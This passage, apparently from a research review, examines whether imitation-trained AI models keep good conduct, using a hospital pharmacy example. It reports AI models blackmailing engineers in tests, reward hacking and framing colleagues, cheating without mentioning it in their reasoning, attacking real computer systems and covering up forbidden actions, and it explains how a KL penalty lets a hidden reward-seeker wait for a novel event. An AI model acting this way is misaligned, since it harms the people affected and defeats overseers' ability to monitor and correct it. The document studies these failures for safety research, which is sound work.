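| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss the ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always passed up an opportunity much like those in the tests. Imitating this conduct made surprisingly little difference. Replies in the next set were more likely to work through why the option was wrong, while those in the first set often ignored it.

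In the advice set, a user asks what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake, so this set is much less like the tests than the other three are. It still worked as well as the best of those three, with about a twenty-eighth of the data.

This result depends on more than the topic. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%, not far below its starting rate. So the model still learns by imitation, but it imitates an AI applying principles that people wrote.

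Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit covering a range of other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had already seen something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic dilemmas like those in the tests. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If a hospital trained its model on staged shortages and then tested it on more staged shortages, the model would score well whether or not its good conduct carried over to other situations.

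The persona theory suggests why reasons help. A character might pass up a chance to blackmail someone because it has principles, suspects a test or hasn't noticed the opportunity. These characters would behave differently in other situations, and the refusal alone doesn't show which of them the model is learning to play. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong rules out most of those without principles. This is only a plausible interpretation, since Kutasov and colleagues found the method through many trials and do not claim to understand fully why it works.

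Good conduct can also depend on the name the model is given. In a test that involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, as did Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the training had taught them facts about a character without fully making them that character. A hospital that gives its pharmacy model a new name and role might get less of Claude's good conduct than it expects.

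### Changing what training data says about AI

If a model takes its idea of an AI partly from fiction, developers could train it on better fiction. That worked in Tice and colleagues' base models, and Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar on a later model. They had language models write documents about Claude's constitution, along with roughly 12,000 stories in which AIs behave well and the narration explains what the AI is thinking. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. After training on a large mixture of documents and stories, the model blackmailed people in 19% of tests, compared with 65% without that training.

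OpenAI had much less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained a model on the documents about misaligned AIs from Tice's study, between pre-training and post-training. The model behaved worse in settings close to the documents, but this mostly disappeared after post-training for reasoning. The documents had no effect on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where a model trained on stories of good AIs scored about the same as one trained on stories of bad ones.

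The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail and gave reasons for its choices, whereas Tice's were about AIs in general. The persona theory also predicts that stories will matter less as a model gets more direct evidence about the Assistant. They should have little effect on how it behaves in conversations, for example, if it has trained on thousands of realistic ones. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, pre-training text matters most in situations that post-training did not cover. It could therefore help in situations nobody foresaw, but tests of familiar tasks will not show this.

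### Lindsey's assessment

Just over nine months later, Jack Lindsey, who co-authored the persona theory, gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

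Some of these attacks began as security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both faults are common in people, which fits the theory's prediction that a misbehaving AI will have familiar vices. But Anthropic had put great effort into giving these models a good character, and that character did not stop them when they believed, or found it convenient to believe, that the ordinary rules did not apply.

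*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These successes are consistent with Lindsey's "often", and Kutasov's experiments had both successes and failures. But researchers can already measure these ten faults well. The results show that a fix can work on new examples of a known fault, which is easier than making it work on a kind of temptation that nobody has described.

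### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. Yudkowsky and Soares hold one extreme view, that an alien agent wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. If the first view is right, the hospital could know the Assistant's character perfectly and still be surprised by what the chatbot does.

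They also describe a possibility in between, in which training teaches the model when to switch characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be lying, because Bob really doesn't know the results and Alice doesn't answer those questions, so examining each character's honesty would not reveal that the user is being misled. A pharmacy model could learn to switch in the same way when someone asks about a shortage it helped to cause.

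An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows traits of the Assistant appearing where the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised an interesting task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. So post-training had done more than teach the model to predict what the Assistant would say. The model could contain an agent separate from the Assistant character, or the Assistant's preferences could have spread into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think there is enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

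They are also unsure whether the theory will stay true. It works best if post-training adds little to what the model already has, or if reusing a human-like character is the easiest way to meet the demands of training. Much more post-training could weaken the first condition. The second could fail if developers train models for work that no human-like character would do, such as directly operating equipment in hundreds of factories far apart. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and they did not find the theory noticeably less useful, but they think it is plausible that the theory will become less useful.

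### Many copies and great power

The advice experiment shows good conduct carrying over from conversation to action. That is a big change for a language model, but a smaller one morally. The user who wants to get round an auditor and the agent that could blackmail an engineer both have a goal and a wrong way of reaching it, and people have long written about that situation. The result is therefore good evidence about situations that combine familiar elements in new ways. It is much weaker evidence about the model that runs in every hospital at once, because the human record has no one in that position whose character the model could infer.

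Marks and colleagues list traits an AI may need that few fictional characters have, including comfort with being switched off, comfort with having no lasting memory, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. They recommend adding characters with these traits to the training data. This would increase coverage, but the writers, like the pharmacists paid to describe imaginary shortages, can only guess what good conduct would look like in a situation they have never been in.

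Even a model with a decent character may be less safe when many copies of it are deployed. Hospitals are partly protected by the differences between colleagues, and using the same model everywhere removes that protection, even if its character is perfectly human. Suppose ten pharmacists at ten hospitals each respond to one shortage rumour in twenty by ordering far too much. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so over the same rumour is about one in ten trillion. If the hospitals instead use ten copies of a model, running at a temperature near zero and given the same message, all ten copies will give the same answer. If the model misjudges one rumour in twenty, all ten hospitals will over-order one time in twenty. Sampling at a higher temperature would vary the replies, but a message that pushes the model towards a worse character would still push every copy the same way.

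The human record lacks examples of what ordinary people would do with great power, and much of what it does contain about power describes power corrupting good people. Marks and colleagues note that a model might simulate a whole story as well as a character, for example by having a helpful Assistant become corrupt, following a plot like that of *Breaking Bad*. Such an Assistant would not be planning to become corrupt, so testing its present intentions would not reveal the problem.

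Favorable opinions of current models also provide limited reassurance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models pretty well aligned. He compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and slightly preferred Claude, though he thought it was a close call. However, few people would give a median human control of every hospital's medicines, and Hubinger remained very worried about future systems.

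*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. Most tests are like showing the network a new fork of a similar design from a familiar angle. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is much further from the training data, and the essay considers the step from chatbot to "running the world" about as large. Developers can shorten the step by training on intermediate cases, such as a model that manages two hospitals, then ten. But the evidence from each stage only shows how the model behaves with the power it has at that stage. Simulating the last stage helps only if the model behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality, and Kutasov's explanation of the blackmail suggests that it may instead treat an invented scenario as a story and act as the AI in that story would.

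## Whether training for results undoes what imitation gave

An imitator with a good character may lose it when developers then train it for results. Suppose a hospital group trains its pharmacy imitator further with reinforcement learning, giving it a point for each day that no ward runs out of a drug. This reward doesn't subtract points for lying to a wholesaler, so if a lie keeps a ward supplied, training makes lying more likely. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for departing from what the original imitator would have done.

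### The KL penalty

The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the usual objective. Training looks for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the imitator, and β is a weight that the developer chooses. The divergence is the average, over what the trained model writes, of

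ln [P(output | trained model) / P(output | reference model)]

Programs usually estimate the KL divergence between the trained model and the imitator one token at a time. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 50% and the imitator gave it 5%, choosing that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the estimate. The textbook explains that developers need to penalise this divergence because the reward often comes from another trained model, which makes mistakes that a model trained only to maximise reward may exploit.

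The ideal result of this training has a simple form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that it is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

P(output after training) = P(output | reference model) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose honest ways of handling a shortage earn a reward of 0.5, a falsified stock record earns 1, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of falsifying the record by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

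| Probability of falsifying, imitator | Probability of falsifying, after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 45 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 96% |

The penalty protects the hospital only if the imitator gave the bad action an extremely low probability to begin with.

Some developers leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training reasoning models, drops it because such models have to move far from their starting point. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty matters most when a learned reward model is reliable only near the outputs it was trained on, and may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse as it lost earlier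 knowledge, and it did worse on general tests throughout.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model. Training still starts from the base model's weights, so the model may keep much of the behavior it learned by imitation, but nothing in the objective preserves it. A check on the final answer also doesn't test how the model reached it. The 2024 claim that a KL penalty keeps every leading language model close to a predictor may therefore no longer be true.

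### Near the predictor but far from the person

The penalty does not close the gap between the imitator and the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show that a model can stay close to a predictor of a trusted person without staying close to the person.

If the reference model gives an action the probability p, a trained model that always takes the action pays

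1 × ln(1/p) = −ln p

Suppose a pharmacist would falsify a stock record once in a trillion cases. A model that always falsified it would have a KL divergence from the pharmacist of about 27.6 nats. But the developer can only measure divergence from a predictor of the pharmacist. If that predictor is uncertain and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is only 6.9 nats, so a model with a total limit of 10 nats can falsify the record every time.

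Even with a perfect predictor, the budget does not guarantee safety. Because the divergence is an average, a model with a budget of 10 could still take the one-in-a-trillion action about 39% of the time. To keep that rate below 1%, a developer would need a budget of about 0.2.

Ordinary training does little to close this gap. If a pharmacist never falsifies records and the imitator gives falsification a probability of one in a thousand, the imitator's average penalty in training is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 per decision. The penalty is large when a predictor rules out something people do, but very small when it leaves a slight chance of something they never do. A model trained to maximize reward can exploit those slight chances. In the extreme case, even if the trained model matches the predictor perfectly and the predictor is very close to the person, the divergence between the trained model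 and the person is infinite, because the model sometimes does what the person never would.

Unfamiliar situations make this worse. Someone who has watched a pharmacist pass up a thousand chances to falsify a record, and knows nothing else about the pharmacist, can't reasonably put the chance of falsification next time much below one in a thousand. In a kind of situation that has never come up, a careful predictor has no observations to go on, so it should give some probability to many different actions, including ones the pharmacist would refuse.

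The paper's main theorem makes this precise for the ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation and favours short ones. Take any explanation of the pharmacist's behaviour, and add the rule "once event E happens, do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, the original and the altered version have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data can have favoured one over the other. If the added rule takes D bits to write down, the altered version keeps at least 2^−D of the original's weight. After E, the trained model can therefore switch to seeking reward at a cost of at most

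D × ln 2

A 14-bit rule would use 9.7 nats, just within an allowance of 10. A real rule would probably be much longer, since it has to describe the event, the reward and a method of searching for good plans. A 1,000-bit rule would use at most 693 nats. But the model uses this amount only once, however long it operates. If a developer allows an average of 0.01 nats per token, the model's allowance over a million tokens is 10,000. The model could imitate the pharmacist faithfully until something new happened, then use the allowance it had accumulated.

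More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. For example, the billionth order is a new event to a model that has seen a million orders, and it takes only a few words to describe.

Some other measures of distance are worse than KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on it would let the trained model give a 1% probability to an action that the person would never take, even if the reference copied the person perfectly.

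### The silent teacher

To look for this effect in a real language model, the researchers set up 256-token conversations between a teacher and a student. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines. An agent that started from the same base model wrote the teacher's lines and earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate program rated each of the student's replies.

The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but could not find a good setting. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, and a high penalty kept the agent from learning anything. So they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

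With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for far more replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently.

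When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the agent with a budget of 10 in 84.7% of comparisons, and to the agent with a budget of 20 in 88.7%. Doubling the conversation's length without raising the budget did not make the silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 made it more frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

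The penalty did not keep the agent behaving like a teacher. A budget of 10 is enough for the agent to make certain something that the reference gives a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a shy student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. They did not measure this. The human record also contains blank worksheets and templates, so some of the probability the reference gives to silence may be accurate prediction of such text rather than uncertainty about teachers.

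The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior in itself, so the result doesn't show that reward-seeking in general is simple enough for a predictor to assign it meaningful probability. The agent was also far from capable enough to look for a way to control its own reward.

### Conduct after reinforcement learning

Experiments on cheating show how larger models behave after training for results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated an Anthropic study with public models. The models earned rewards for writing programs that passed tests, but they could pass by cheating. In one version, the prompt described the ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. The researchers trained four models, each with the penalty β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Every model learned to cheat in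 most of these settings, though a higher penalty tended to slow the learning.

Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. Golechha and colleagues saw this only inconsistently. One model with 32 billion parameters framed a colleague in 27% of the tests for that behaviour, but misbehaved no more than 7% of the time in every other test. In another version, a smaller model learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead of the prompt. It framed the colleague 65% of the time in one training run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed.

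The penalty may also have made the cheating harder to detect. In two comparisons, the model with the higher penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The researchers do not claim that the penalty caused this, because they did not repeat the comparisons with more seeds. It is plausible, though, because the penalty applies to every token and most of the tokens are in the reasoning. A model can therefore avoid much of the penalty by reasoning as the imitator would and departing from it only in the final program. A hospital that read the model's reasoning would then see what a careful pharmacist might write, and could miss the cheating.

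Evidence from commercial models is less controlled. Anthropic has since studied its models' attacks on real computer systems in more detail, and now counts four incidents. It again found recklessness and biased reasoning, and the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When the company recreated one of these situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misconduct this serious.

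The evidence on biased reasoning points away from reinforcement learning as the cause. Anthropic found examples of it during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Biased reasoning decreased when more situations designed to teach good conduct were added to the reinforcement learning. The company did not find a single root cause. Recklessness is more consistent with training for results, since these models kept pursuing the tasks they were given and showed no sign of other goals. A model can therefore cause serious harm without having become the reward-seeker the theorem describes.

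Several models acting together can also cause the harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that together attacked another company.

### Avoiding what a person might never do

Several researchers have proposed ways for AI systems to exceed human ability while still behaving much as people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests replacing the ordinary predictor with a cautious imitator that asks for help when its best models of the demonstrator disagree. The system would then avoid anything the demonstrator might not do, rather than only what the demonstrator would not do.

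Suppose two models of the pharmacist remain plausible. One gives falsifying a record a probability of one in a thousand, and the other, which is correct, gives it one in a trillion. An ordinary predictor that gives the models equal weight averages the two probabilities, so making the action certain requires a KL divergence of 7.6 nats from that predictor. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability, which raises the required divergence to 27.6 nats. As long as the correct model is among those it considers, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the pharmacist would. Any trained model within a given KL limit of this imitator is therefore within the same limit of the pharmacist.

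Besides a list that includes the correct model, the proposal needs a practical way to compute the imitator. Nobody has found one, so the paper has no experiments on it. A developer could approximate the imitator with a few separately trained models, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because those models might leave out an important possibility.

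This method also gives up much of the system's ability. The system is most likely to stop or ask in a shortage unlike any before, which is when the hospital would most want superhuman help. The budget limits ability further because it treats rare discoveries and rare crimes alike. Choosing the best of 60,000 attempts by an imitator uses a budget of about 10. A new way to make ifosfamide that the imitator would propose once in a trillion trillion attempts would need 55. People can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps towards it, and this method rules out many such steps. The researchers expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance.

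### Choosing among an imitator's better actions

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how strongly a system can favour any action. The system ranks an imitator's possible actions by expected results, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by the imitator's probabilities. With q at 1%, the model would in effect consider a hundred typical responses to a shortage and use the best.

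No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the imitator, so for any kind of harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the imitator

This is the coverage bound with C set to 1/q. The developer chooses a small C in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. The bound also limits the probability of each action, whereas a limit on KL divergence only constrains an average. A quantilizer with q at one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 from the imitator. It would take a one-in-a-trillion action at most once in 45 million cases, while a KL limit of 10 would allow that action 39% of the time.

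The guarantee is still relative to the imitator, so an unsure predictor causes the same problem for quantilization. If the imitator falsifies records once in a thousand cases, a quantilizer with q at 1% might do so in one case in ten. The method depends on the imitator's mistakes being rare or mild enough for the hospital to tolerate them a hundred times as often.

Quantilizing limits the system's ability, because the system can only choose among things the imitator might have done. A plan that the imitator would produce once in a million attempts will appear at most once in ten thousand. On a long task, quantilizing each of ten decisions separately can turn the factor of 100 into 100¹⁰, which makes the guarantee useless. The system has to choose among whole plans instead, and an imitator seldom produces an excellent plan for a whole month.

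### Imitating a person with AI assistants

Paul Christiano's approach, amplification, still trains the model by imitation but aims to improve the demonstrator. A developer first trains a model to imitate a person. The person then answers harder questions with the help of several copies of the model, and the developer trains a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together. Copies of the new model help the person in the next round.

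If the person consults ten assistants each time, the first round produces a model of 11 people's work, the second 111 and the third 1,111. A pharmacist facing a national shortage could ask one assistant to estimate demand, another to check substitutes and another to look for unfairness in the plan, and each could pass parts of its job to assistants of its own. No person has to manage the whole country's stock, and each small job can resemble something a pharmacist has done before. If an unfamiliar situation can be divided this way, the approach turns it into many familiar ones.

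Amplification assumes that imitation is very accurate, since each round imitates the result of the last. If each of 1,111 contributions had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error that ruined the final answer, that answer would be wrong about 67% of the time, unless some assistants caught the errors. Amplification also assumes that good conduct in each part produces good conduct overall. For example, an assistant that finds the cheapest supplier may not know that another assistant has just promised that supplier's stock to a children's hospital.

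Amplification gives up work that nobody can divide into short jobs. If Byrnes is right about frozen models, a thousand assistants working for ten minutes each could not develop a new subject, and amplification would create a very large and careful organisation that rarely produced a deep new idea.

### Wyeth's proposal and Byrnes's objection

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of agents, worked with Abram Demski to develop a related proposal called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. It starts with a person and an AI advisor that is only slightly smarter. They communicate under strict rules that should guarantee the person is, on average, no worse off for listening. A developer records what the pair does and trains an imitator on it. The imitator then takes the person's place and gets an advisor slightly smarter than itself.

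Christiano's method gets its extra ability from many copies working together, whereas Wyeth's gets it from the advisors. Developers could train the advisors by any method, so the advisors may be hostile, and the rules have to protect the person from them. Wyeth illustrates the problem with a choice between a certain $6 and a gamble that picks one of ten coded numbers at random and pays $10 if a particular binary digit of the decoded number is 1. The person can't break the code but can check an answer.

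If the advisor decodes seven of the numbers and all seven would pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, and the person should take it. If the advisor decodes only five, it may have held back the other five because they lose, so the person can count on only $5 and should refuse. But knowing the limits of the advisor's ability can make its advice safe to use. If the person knows that the other five are too hard for even the advisor to decode, it can't have held them back because they lose, so about half of them should pay. The gamble is then worth about $7.50, and the person should accept.

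In the most cautious version, the person asks for a proof of a particular statement, and a program reports only whether the advisor has produced a valid one. Wyeth hopes to extend the rules to looser kinds of argument, but most of the mathematics is not yet done. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone did everything right. He has since begun to doubt that the plan would work as it stands, because a language model can store the results of an enormous amount of calculation during pre-training, so its limits are very hard to determine.

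The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe. Byrnes objects that the first imitator would not keep learning as the person does, and so would already be much less capable than the person it replaced. A developer could add a separate method of continual learning, but the system would then no longer be a pure imitator, and the safety argument would no longer apply. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player learns from people who were always kind to the ghosts. If it keeps learning with the game's score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

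Wyeth replied that he wants better algorithms that imitate people for longer, including how they learn, rather than a second objective. A developer would start with a powerful general learning method, then train it on human behaviour until it updated its own weights in the way a person learns. Byrnes asked why anyone who could do this would need advisors, since a million fast copies of one good researcher might be enough. Wyeth answered that nobody knows how to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, and no person has lived that long. He said copies that worked for shorter periods would be useful, but he expected them to fall behind systems trained in easier ways.

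Wyeth's answer is coherent. The system it describes fits neither of Byrnes's two options, limited imitation and ruthless search, because it would keep learning without a score to maximise. But the system would have to copy both how people acquire a new ability and what they do with it. The Pac-Man player would have to improve at the game the way its demonstrators did, and still spare a ghost whenever they would have, even if that lost it points.
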